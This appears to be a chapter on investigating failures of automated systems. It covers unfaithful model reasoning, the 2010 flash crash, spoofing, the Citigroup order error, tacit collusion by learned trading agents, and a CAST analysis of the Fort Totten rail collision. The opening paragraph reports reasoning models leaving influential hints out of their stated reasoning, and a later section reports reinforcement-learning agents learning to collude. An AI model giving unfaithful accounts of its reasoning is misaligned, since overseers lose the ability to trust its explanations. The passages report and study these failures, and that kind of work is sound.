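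Models that write out long reasoning before they answer can also leave out what influenced the answer. Chen and co-authors, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may behave differently, so an investigator should test the version that failed.

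Suppose a language model advises a flow manager to close a route, citing a thunderstorm. The engineer can delete the storm from the input and run the model again, several times because its answers may vary. If the model still recommends closing the route, the storm was not necessary for the advice. The written reason is still worth recording because it gives the engineer something to test first and may have persuaded the manager.

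### Should safety-critical decisions use only interpretable models?

Some researchers think engineers should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also argues that interpretable models are often just as accurate, especially when the data consists of a limited number of meaningful quantities.

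The traffic-signal results support her view for that kind of data. Lei and colleagues tested the neural network and also programs of a few lines that a language model had written in advance. On three traffic patterns that neither had trained on, the average delay was 8.7, 8.5 and 9.4 seconds for the network and 9.1, 9.2 and 9.1 seconds for the programs. One of the researchers found and changed a threshold in a program in under 30 seconds, while a similar change to the network would have required retraining it. This was an informal test by someone who already knew the programs, but the difference is plausible.

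Critics reply that a model's accuracy matters more than whether people can understand how it works. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), notes that doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials before anyone knew how they worked. Seeing how a model works may not help people catch its mistakes either. In experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how it worked were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

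London's comparison is weaker for systems that must handle rare events. A drug trial can show that a treatment works on average, but the learned signal controller also did well on average and still failed when an ambulance came. The apartment experiment is only partly relevant to investigating failures, because its participants had to make quick estimates. An engineer who has a week to examine one failure can use details that would be distracting in a quick estimate.

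Vision is the hardest case for Rudin's side because nobody has written a short program that recognises pedestrians in pictures as well as a large network does. Some models first identify named concepts, such as wheels or legs, and base their decision on those. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a method that lets people mark misleading concepts so that engineers can remove them and retrain the model. But an opaque network still finds the concepts in the picture, and it may detect "legs" from a shadow.

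Engineers can also check some properties of a network without understanding it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* gives the example of proving that a network always advises an aircraft to climb when another is below it and both are flying level. This works because engineers can state the rule exactly in terms of the network's inputs. They cannot state "brake for pedestrians" that way, since nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

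A ban on all opaque models would therefore do little harm to signal control but could make automated vehicles worse at detecting people. A narrower rule is easier to defend. If a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, the operator should have to use it or show why not. If none does, the operator should have to keep the records needed for a replay and put a separate, readable limit on what the model's output can do.

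## Failures produced by several systems acting on each other

When several programs react to each other, as trading programs do all day, they can produce a failure that a firm would not discover by reading its own program's code, testing it or limiting its output. Nobody writes a specification for the market as a whole, so the failure can occur even if every program meets its own specification.

### A loop in which every part works

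In a hypothetical example, a fund's program has to sell a large number of contracts. To avoid standing out, each minute it sells 10% of what the whole market traded the minute before. Everyone else's ordinary trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute. Fast traders buy what the program sells, but they want to hold very little, so they resell it within seconds, often to each other.

The table compares a calm market with a nervous one. Each contract the program sells leads to five trades in total in the calm market and 15 in the nervous one, because buyers who want to keep a contract are hard to find there.

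| Minute | Calm: program sells | Calm: market total | Nervous: program sells | Nervous: market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 17,500 | 2,500 | 47,500 |
| 3 | 1,750 | 18,750 | 4,750 | 81,250 |
| 4 | 1,875 | 19,375 | 8,125 | 131,875 |

In the calm market, the program's sales level off at 2,000 contracts a minute. In the nervous one, they reach eight times their starting level by the fourth minute and are still growing. The outcome depends on the loop's gain, which is the number of extra contracts the program sells in one minute for each extra contract it sold the minute before. The gain here is 10% of the number of trades per contract, or 0.5 in the calm market and 1.5 in the nervous one. When the gain is below 1, the effect of each sale dies away, but when it is above 1, the effect grows until something outside the loop stops it.

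Nobody broke a rule in either market. The program kept to 10%, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the exchange matched the orders correctly. An engineer who replayed the program on recorded data would also find nothing wrong, because recorded volume does not rise when the replayed program sells. The gain can also pass 1 without any software change, because buyers have become cautious.

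### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had been falling for much of 6 May 2010 when they collapsed and then recovered within about half an hour. The S&P 500 index was down 4.35% at 2:40 p.m. in New York and 8.58% a few minutes later, according to slides by SEC staff (2010). The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract on that index. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000.

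Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day's events from trading records and interviews. They took 12 days to produce preliminary findings. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010) announced the full report on 1 October, almost five months after the crash.

The futures market was easier to reconstruct than the share market because all E-minis trade on one exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. For each trade, its records gave the two accounts, the price, the quantity, the time to the nearest second and a sequence number within that second. They also showed which side had accepted a price already on offer. Investigators could work out what each account held at any moment by adding its purchases and subtracting its sales.

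In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used these records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They looked for accounts that traded regularly but ended each day holding almost nothing, and classified the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders. They selected these accounts using their trading in the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its category.

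The table follows the report by SEC and CFTC staff, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investor starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 of them |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders pass contracts back and forth, and the E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy are down to under 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
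| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The official report does not name the investor, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, a blog post of October 2010, described the result as a loop like the one above, in which early selling raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

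Fast traders provided much of that volume. In the 14 seconds before the pause they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report. A program that used volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb would have badly overestimated the number of willing buyers.

The published figures give a rough estimate of the gain. On the three previous days, the market traded about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, a program limited to 9% of volume would have needed about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold 35,000 in 13 minutes. If it kept to its target, the market was trading about 30,000 contracts a minute, five times the usual volume. If all the extra trading was a reaction to the program, each contract it sold led to about nine trades. Multiplying nine by 9% gives a gain of about 0.8.

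A loop with that gain settles, but only after multiplying the volume by five. The true average gain was probably lower, because the market was already busy before 2:32. The gain could still have exceeded 1 in the last few minutes, when buyers were disappearing.

During the five-second pause, nobody could trade but anyone could enter new orders. The recovery that followed suggests that buyers existed but had not arrived fast enough. If prices had fallen because of very bad news about the companies, five seconds should have made little difference. The pause is weaker evidence about who had driven the price down, since it stopped everyone at once.

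### Rival explanations of the 2010 crash

SEC and CFTC staff centred their account of the crash on the sell program, which ran in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summarised the findings as "there was no one culprit". The investor behind the program had sold at least as many contracts in a single day during the previous 12 months without a crash. The investor took more than five hours over that earlier sale and took price into account, so the size of the order cannot explain the crash by itself.

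Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the program mattered much. Their best argument is that, according to the official figures, the program sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, while the price was rising, so the market could sometimes absorb its sales. But the program could still have contributed to the earlier fall, because there were far fewer buyers before the pause than after it.

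The market-data company Nanex went further and argued that the program never sold at prices buyers were already bidding, but only posted its own offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's trades in another paper called *The Flash Crash* and found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best price available. This contradicts Nanex's claim. The exchange's records could settle the disagreement, but they are confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues could publish only totals for groups of traders.

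The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never more than 1,500. But in the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of these extra contracts, which passed the selling pressure on to the share market.

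Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast traders responded to price changes in the same way as on the previous three days, while the slower market makers did not. This is a weaker defence of the fast traders than it may seem, because the same trading rule can be harmless on a quiet day and make a crash worse. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

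The researchers' wording about fast traders changed between versions. In December 2010, they wrote that fast traders had made the fall worse. In May 2014, they wrote that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. In the abstract of the final paper, published in 2017, they wrote only that these traders' pattern of trading did not change. The paper's statistics compare holdings with prices and, as the researchers acknowledge, cannot show which caused which. The paper is also not independent of the official account, which relied partly on an early version of it. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC, as employees or contractors.

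Menkveld and Yueshen offer a further explanation that depends on the same risk being traded in several places. When E-minis are cheaper than SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the index, arbitrage traders normally buy E-minis while selling SPY. This brings buyers from the share market into the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link between the markets may have broken during the crash, leaving futures sellers to find buyers in the futures market alone.

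### The case against Navinder Sarao

Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao of manipulating the E-mini. CFTC (2015) describes a program that typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each one price level from the next. The orders stayed far enough above the market price that nobody was likely to accept them, and Sarao cancelled them later. Placing such orders is known as spoofing. Other traders see many apparent sellers, expect the price to fall, and lower their own offers.

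In 2016 a US court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). This is narrower than admitting that he caused the crash, and the CFTC had alleged only that he contributed to the conditions that led to it.

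His orders alone were probably not enough to cause the crash. The complaint lists 12 days as examples of his conduct, and nothing like the crash happened on the other 11. He also switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall. His orders could still have been a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the crash, for example if they had already driven buyers away.

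Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected his role, because their data contained only completed trades and his orders were not meant to execute. The table gives a test for his role and for each of the other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The sell program pushed the price down | Whether the price fell more after its sales than after equally large sales by others |
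| Fast traders made the fall worse | Whether buyers outside their group had to be offered lower prices just after the fast traders began selling their holdings |
| The link between futures and shares broke | Whether the gap between E-mini and SPY prices opened before the steepest fall or after it |
| Sarao's orders drove buyers away | Whether offers to buy shrank when his orders appeared and returned when he cancelled them, on this and other days |

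The third test is the most demanding because it compares times recorded by clocks in two markets. The futures records that Kirilenko and colleagues used give times only to the nearest second, but a fast trader can react within milliseconds.

The four explanations are also compatible with each other. It is likely that the sell program entered a market already short of buyers and that fast trading then deepened the fall. The evidence is too weak to show how much Sarao's orders and the broken link added to the fall.

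### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

Finding the cause is much easier when one firm has made an identifiable mistake. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, according to the FCA. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,655, so the order came to $444 billion.

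| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Order created | $444 billion |
| Blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion |
| Passed to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm worked as intended, selling the order in portions that were to be spread over the rest of the day. This limited the damage, because the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the order when the trader cancelled it. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as it had meant to, and European share prices briefly crashed.

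The faults were in the controls applied before the order reached the algorithm. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a pop-up window showed the trader 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. No control rejected the whole basket for being impossibly large. Citigroup's real-time monitoring was also ineffective, and the bank did not dispute the findings, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024).

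The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA on the case.

The but-for test works well here because no other firm had any reason to sell those shares in Citigroup's place. If the order had contained the right number, about $1.3 billion of sales would not have happened. The test is less informative for the 2010 sell program, because investors were already worried about European government debt that day and some of them might have sold even if Waddell & Reed had not.

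Even in the Citigroup case, the order is easier to explain than the size of the price fall. Trading was probably thin because of a public holiday in Britain, and other firms' programs may have sold as prices dropped. The regulators could fine Citigroup for weak controls without measuring those effects.

The cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025 would be much harder to reconstruct than the flash crash that SEC and CFTC staff reconstructed in 2010. Crypto exchanges automatically sell a customer's holdings when a price fall means they may no longer cover the customer's borrowing. Each forced sale can lower the price enough to set off the next, even if every exchange's software works as designed. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions closed this way in about a day. No regulator supervises all the exchanges involved, and they report to no common audit trail, so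 investigators would first have to merge the exchanges' private records.

### Simulating the participants

When no single mistake explains a failure, investigators can build an agent-based simulation. They write a small program for each type of participant, connect the programs to a simulated exchange and let them trade. Simulated prices change when a participant behaves differently, unlike prices replayed from a recording. Hayes and co-authors (2012) built such a market with settings based on the E-mini, and Kirilenko and colleagues cite it as support for their categories of trader. The simulator *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) also models the time messages take to travel, which matters when two programs race to trade at the same price.

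A simulation of a market crash is easy to build, and two different sets of trading rules can produce the same fall in price, one because the seller is too fast and the other because the buyers are too timid. A match with the recorded prices is therefore weak evidence for either set of rules. Investigators should set the rules using data from ordinary days, then check whether the simulation reproduces details of the crash that they did not use to build it, such as how many contracts fast traders held each second.

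Investigators can then remove one participant and run the simulation again. The result depends heavily on what they assume the other participants would have done. Suppose three market makers each buy 1,000 of the 3,000 contracts that investors want to sell, and an investigator removes one of the market makers.

| Assumption about the other two | Result |
|---|---|
| They send exactly the same orders | 1,000 contracts find no buyer, and the price drops sharply |
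| They keep their rules, which tell them to buy more as the price falls | Each buys 1,500 at a slightly lower price |
| They would have run their businesses differently without this competitor | They might hold more, or hold less, or a new firm might have replaced it |

The assumption in the first row is the easiest to use because the recorded orders are available, but it is the least realistic. Trading programs change their orders within milliseconds when the market moves. A finding that "without this firm the crash would not have happened" is worth little if it holds only when competitors never react, and much more if it also holds when they adapt in several plausible ways.

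### Sharing out a failure among participants

Removing participants one at a time also counts some of the harm twice. In another hypothetical market, investigators simulate every combination of a large seller, a group of fast traders and a spoofer.

| Present | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| Seller | 2% |
| Fast traders | 0% |
| Spoofer | 1% |
| Seller and fast traders | 5% |
| Seller and spoofer | 3% |
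| Fast traders and spoofer | 1% |
| All three | 9% |

Removing the seller reduces the fall by 8 percentage points, removing the fast traders by 6, and removing the spoofer by 4. The reductions add up to 18 points, twice the actual fall, because much of the fall required two or three of them acting together.

The Shapley value avoids the double counting. Investigators add the participants one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and average what each participant adds. The seller adds 2 points in each of the two orders where it comes first. When it comes second, it adds 5 after the fast traders and 2 after the spoofer. It adds 8 in each of the two orders where it comes last, so its average is 4.5. The same calculation gives 2.5 for the fast traders and 2 for the spoofer, and the three shares add up to 9.

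The method needs a simulation for every combination of participants. Sixteen fast traders have 65,536 combinations, so investigators have to group similar accounts, and the grouping affects the shares. The shares also don't measure blame. If two participants were both necessary for a crash, the method assigns half to each, even if one broke the law and the other traded normally. Investigators can use the shares to decide where a new control would reduce harm most, but they need to consider the law and each firm's duties to decide who was at fault.

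### Learned agents that arrive at the same behaviour

In all the cases so far, someone could in principle have read each program's rules. When participants use learned components, several can come to behave alike even though nobody wrote a common rule and the participants never exchanged a message.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which agents used reinforcement learning to trade. The agents had some information about an asset's value and traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. If every agent trades heavily on its information, the price moves quickly and each earns little. The agents instead learned to trade less heavily and shared higher profits, and the market became less liquid and its prices less accurate.

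This happened in two ways. When random trading moved prices only slightly, the agents learned to treat an unusual price as a sign that one of them had traded too heavily, and they all then traded heavily for a while. When random trading was stronger, they held back because of a shared bias in how they learned. Suppose heavy trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 6, but chance makes an agent lose 20 the first time it trades heavily. It may then trade heavily too rarely to discover that doing so earns more on average. An agent that is lucky the first time keeps trading heavily and soon corrects its overestimate. Because only the unlucky error lasts, every agent is pushed towards caution.

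An investigator who has copies of the agents can distinguish learned punishment from a learning bias by forcing one agent to trade heavily in a simulator. If the others respond and later return to caution, they have learned to punish. If they carry on as before, a learning bias is more likely. Searching the firms' e-mails for an agreement would find nothing in either case. Calvano and co-authors ran this kind of test on price-setting programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) and found that the programs punished a rival's price cut, then gradually raised prices again.

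Evidence is mixed on whether language models would tend to buy and sell together. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, had them trade in a simulated market and found that they closely followed the strategies in their instructions, so firms that used similar instructions could end up making similar trades. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models copied other traders less than people do and relied more on their own information. However, they did follow the crowd when the researchers guided them to maximise profit and following was the profitable choice, and a trading firm would probably give similar guidance.

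These are all simulations or laboratory experiments, so they show what learned agents can do, not how often they do it in real markets. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and then act alike under stress. The risk is large even if each model seldom sells. Suppose each of 20 firms has a model that sells heavily on one day in ten. If the models are independent, at least half of the firms will sell heavily on the same day about once in 140,000 days. If all 20 use the same model with the same data, all will sell heavily on one day in ten.

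After a crash, a regulator could test whether firms' trading models share a weakness by feeding each model the same recorded inputs and counting how many sell. Agreement on inputs from the day of the crash is weak evidence, because bad news can lead unrelated models to sell. The regulator should also test inputs from quiet days, and inputs with changes that no sensible trader would act on. If most of the models sell in response to the same meaningless change, they probably share a training set, a supplier or a fault.

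## From the technical fault to the accident report

After engineers find the technical fault, someone still has to explain why the organisation put the faulty system into service, why it failed to notice the fault, and who should change what. In aviation and rail, independent accident boards usually do this. Securities trading has no such board, so most of what the public learns about a trading failure comes from the regulator's case against the firm.

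### How accident boards work

Most boards follow a model from aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO's rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country, may each send a representative.

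Accident reports leave out blame because a technician who expects dismissal or a lawsuit has a motive to hide a mistake, and nobody can correct a hidden mistake. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside accident investigations. A national authority can still release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, lawyers may not use the NTSB's accident reports, which contain the board's conclusions, as evidence in a civil suit for damages, but they can use the factual reports of individual investigators.

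Annex 13 covers accidents and serious incidents involving aircraft. It does not normally cover a computer failure that delays thousands of flights but endangers none. That is probably why the Civil Aviation Authority, and not the UK's air accident board, has reviewed the failures at NATS.

The NTSB cannot employ experts on every machine, so it invites organisations whose products, staff or services were involved to join the investigation as parties. Their engineers work in groups led by NTSB staff. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties help collect facts and may propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on it.

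The NTSB's party system gives investigators the help of the people who know the equipment best, but they also have the most reason to steer investigators away from a fault. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND study commissioned by the NTSB, warned of this conflict and recommended using more outside experts. The NTSB can also expel a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for publishing details that investigators had not yet checked. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. Expulsion is an awkward penalty because the NTSB also loses the company's help.

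The final report sets out the findings, the probable cause and recommendations to named organisations. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. In 2006 it urged the Washington Metro to retire its oldest railcars early or strengthen them. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), Metro replied that strengthening them was not feasible and that it would keep them until new cars arrived in 2014. In 2009 one of those cars was at the front of a train that hit another train near Fort Totten station, and the impact crushed 63 feet of the car's 75-foot length.

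A board can give advice before it publishes its final report. Three months after that collision, the NTSB issued nine recommendations about train control, six of them urgent (METRO Magazine, 2009). The final report came ten months later.

### Findings from enforcement and recalls

Financial regulators can compel firms to hand over evidence, and the orders against Knight Capital and Citigroup explain those failures in detail. But a regulator investigates to prove that someone broke a rule, so it has less reason to pursue causes that were legal. Firms usually settle, which gives them some influence over the wording of the order. The process is also slow. The order against Knight came 14 months after its failure, and the fines on Citigroup came two years after its own.

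Enforcement is least useful when several programs cause a crash together and every firm has followed the rules. The SEC and CFTC staff report on the May 2010 crash is the best-known exception, because its purpose was to explain the event rather than to punish a firm.

The US regulator NHTSA looks for safety defects in vehicles and can order a recall, though manufacturers usually agree to one first. It does not have to know the cause of a defect. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a US appeals court ruled that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use. NHTSA can therefore press for a recall of learned driving software that keeps making the same dangerous mistake, even if nobody can explain the mistake. Engineers at other companies may then learn that the software was unsafe but not why. NHTSA also depends heavily on what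 companies tell it, and Cruise's first reports left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco.

### Three ways to organise the causes

Investigators traditionally arrange causes as a chain of events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accepts that such chains work well when a physical part breaks, but objects that the choice of model also affects which facts investigators collect. Someone looking for a sequence of events may not ask about a budget decision made three years earlier. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the belief in a single root cause "root cause seduction". This belief leads companies to fix symptoms and then have the same accident again.

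AcciMap, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1990s, sorts the causes of an accident into levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators, company management, operational management, people's actions and physical events, and finally the equipment and its surroundings. Investigators place each decision or event at its level and draw arrows to whatever it influenced.

Leveson's model, STAMP, treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on a picture of the current situation, called a process model. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even if no part has broken and everyone has followed instructions. CAST is the method for investigating an accident with STAMP, and Leveson devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to it. Thomas (2013),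 in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguishes CAST from STPA, which uses the same model to look for inadequate control in a design before anything has gone wrong.

| Method | Main question | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of events | What happened just before, and what led to that? | Old decisions, missing feedback, conditions with no clear date |
| AcciMap | Which decisions at each level made the accident possible? | Exactly what information failed to reach whom |
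| CAST | Why did each controller's actions seem reasonable, and why did the controls fail together? | Which of the many flaws mattered most |

Studies comparing these methods have not found one that is clearly best. Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson (2014) analysed the 2007 Grayrigg train derailment in England with AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian board's model based on layers of defence. All three could represent the wider system. STAMP followed systems theory most closely, but the other two gave more concise results. Paul Salmon and co-authors (2012) compared AcciMap, STAMP and a third method on a fatal gorge-walking accident in New Zealand. AcciMap has no fixed list of causes, so analysts can record anything relevant, but this makes it hard to combine results from several accidents.

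Studies that compare methods of accident analysis usually start from a finished official report. They show how each method organizes known facts, but not whether investigators using it would have collected better evidence or prevented more accidents.

### The collision near Fort Totten

At 4:58 p.m. on 22 June 2009, Metro train 112 ran into the back of train 214, which had stopped on the line near Fort Totten. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112, and emergency crews took 52 to hospital. This account follows the NTSB's report. The system lost track of something it was supposed to detect, as a camera model can, though no learned component was involved.

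Metro's network has about 3,000 track circuits, which detect trains. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of the section. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver. The control system treats a missing signal as a train, so a broken wire or a power cut should stop traffic rather than cause a collision.

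Five days before the accident, a crew replaced the device that connects one circuit's transmitter to the rails. To get a usable signal, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. At that setting, stray pulses from the transmitter passed through the metal equipment rack into the receiver and resembled the real signal. The receiver therefore indicated an empty track even when a train was on it. In later tests, the circuit detected trains at both 30% and 60%, so a technician could have made the symptom disappear by adjusting the power, without finding its cause.

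For five days the circuit missed almost every train. The system sends speed commands only to trains it detects, so each train's authorised speed fell to zero. Most trains coasted into the next section and got their normal speed back. A six-car train was about 450 feet long and the section was 738 feet, so a train could remain undetected only if it stopped within a stretch of about 288 feet. Train 214, which was following another train closely, entered at only about 25 mph and stopped inside the section. The system then commanded train 112 to travel at 55 mph. Train 112's operator pressed the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late.

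### Working through CAST

The NTSB did not use CAST, but its report contains most of the facts the method needs. An analyst begins by naming the loss and the hazard. Under MIT OpenCourseWare's student instructions for this exercise, the hazard must describe the state of the whole system, not the behaviour of one part. Here the loss is the deaths and injuries, and the hazard is two trains too close together for the second to stop. Naming a faulty track circuit as the hazard would be wrong because it would limit the search to circuits. The rule the system had to enforce is that trains stay far enough apart, even when detection fails.

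Next the analyst draws the control structure, with instructions going down and feedback coming up. At the bottom, the software that calculates speed commands controls the trains. Above it are the train operators, the control centre, the maintenance and engineering departments, Metro's managers and its board of directors. The structure also includes two bodies outside Metro: the Tri-State Oversight Committee, which supervised Metro's safety for Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia, and the Federal Transit Administration (FTA).

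The analyst then examines the physical equipment and the software. The speed-command software used only the present state of each circuit and kept no record of where trains had been. A train cannot leave one section of track without entering another. If the software had treated each train as present until a neighbouring section detected it, train 112 would probably have stayed where it was. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar flaw, since it discarded an object's history.

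The control centre's computer followed trains from section to section, but if every sign of a train disappeared for 30 seconds, it removed the train from the display without an alarm. Programmers had added this feature because flickering circuits created more than 1,000 false trains a week, but it could also remove a real train.

Investigators using the method ask why the people and organisations involved thought their actions made sense at the time. Saying "the crew should have stayed" only describes what the crew did not do.

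| Controller | What went wrong | Why it could seem reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Installation crew | Left the circuit flickering between "occupied" and "vacant" | They thought it had detected two trains, and they had reported the flickering |
| Next maintenance crew | Passed the circuit after a test at one end | The written maintenance instructions required only that test |
| Control centre | Did not act on alarms from the circuit | Such alarms came about 8,000 times a week and cleared themselves |
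| Train operators | Did not report losing their speed commands | Brief losses were common in heavy traffic |
| Manufacturer | Gave no test for the stray pulses | It knew of a similar effect and considered it harmless |
| Metro's board | Did not ask enough about unfinished safety work | Managers' safety figures included escalator and car-park injuries |
| Oversight committee and FTA | Did not make Metro correct known problems | Neither had enough legal authority |

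Eight thousand alarms a week averages one every 76 seconds. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of the alarms, so repairing those circuits first would have made the remaining alarms much easier to take seriously.

The last part of the analysis looks for flaws throughout the structure, especially missing feedback. The clearest example began four years earlier, on 7 June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect one stopped train and then another. Both times, the operator of the following train saw the one ahead and braked, stopping about 50 feet short the first time and 20 feet the second. Nobody reported this to Metro's engineers, one of whom learned of it by overhearing a conversation.

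Within two weeks, the engineers had issued a bulletin requiring technicians to test the middle of each circuit, because a faulty circuit could detect trains at its ends but miss them in the middle. They also wrote a program to search past records for trains that had disappeared. They ran it weekly for about a year, then passed it to the maintenance department with advice to run it monthly, but Metro could find no record that anyone did. The NTSB interviewed five technicians and one supervisor in 2009, and none of them knew about the 2005 bulletin.

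The NTSB carried out the middle test after the accident and confirmed that it would have exposed the fault near Fort Totten. Metro had sent the instruction to its technicians but received no information on whether they were following it.

The NTSB had seen a similar problem after a collision in 1996, when it recommended that Metro make sure staff received and understood safety notices. Metro began requiring employees to sign for the notices, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptable. The signatures could show that employees had received a notice, but not that anyone now tested circuits differently.

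One of the engineers had kept the old Rosslyn equipment in his office. His test instrument could not display the high frequencies of the stray pulses, so he had never found the cause of the fault. In 2009 investigators tested the same equipment and found pulses like those at Fort Totten. Stored records showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been failing to detect trains on and off since at least 1988.

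### Do systemic methods lead to action?

Critics of systemic methods say that they attribute an accident to so many causes that no action follows. If the manufacturer, two crews, the control centre, the board and the federal government all contributed, each can wait for the others to act. The NTSB's report on Fort Totten has 40 findings and lists Metro's "lack of a safety culture" among the contributing factors. An investigator could write that after almost any accident, and it gives a manager no specific action to take.

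Investigators can search widely for causes and still recommend something specific. Those who use CAST break "safety culture" down into missing controls and identify who was responsible for each. At Metro, one missing control was a check on whether technicians had adopted the middle test, which was the responsibility of the engineering or maintenance department. The NTSB also made its recommendations more specific than its list of causes. It told Metro to remove all circuit equipment of the type that had failed and to verify that staff acted on bulletins. It told the manufacturer, by then part of Alstom, to write guidelines for finding the stray pulses.

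Events since then partly support the reply. The NTSB had recommended that the federal government seek more power over transit safety, and Congress gave the FTA that power in 2012. A stronger commission replaced the oversight committee in 2019. An investigation that stopped at the circuit would have given no reason for either change. But in January 2015 a passenger died when smoke filled a Metro tunnel, and the NTSB again criticised Metro's safety management.

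Organisational findings can also be useful in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *June 2009 Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2011) presents the collision as a case study on safety culture. Reactors have no track circuits, but their operators also issue test procedures that staff may never adopt.

CAST does not rank the flaws it finds, as its critics rightly say. Investigators can rank them by applying the but-for test to each flaw and comparing the cost of each repair. At Fort Totten, the middle test would rank first, because it takes a technician a few minutes. Replacing the railcars would have cost far more and would not have prevented the collision, though it might have saved lives.

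### What boards lack when the fault is in a learned component

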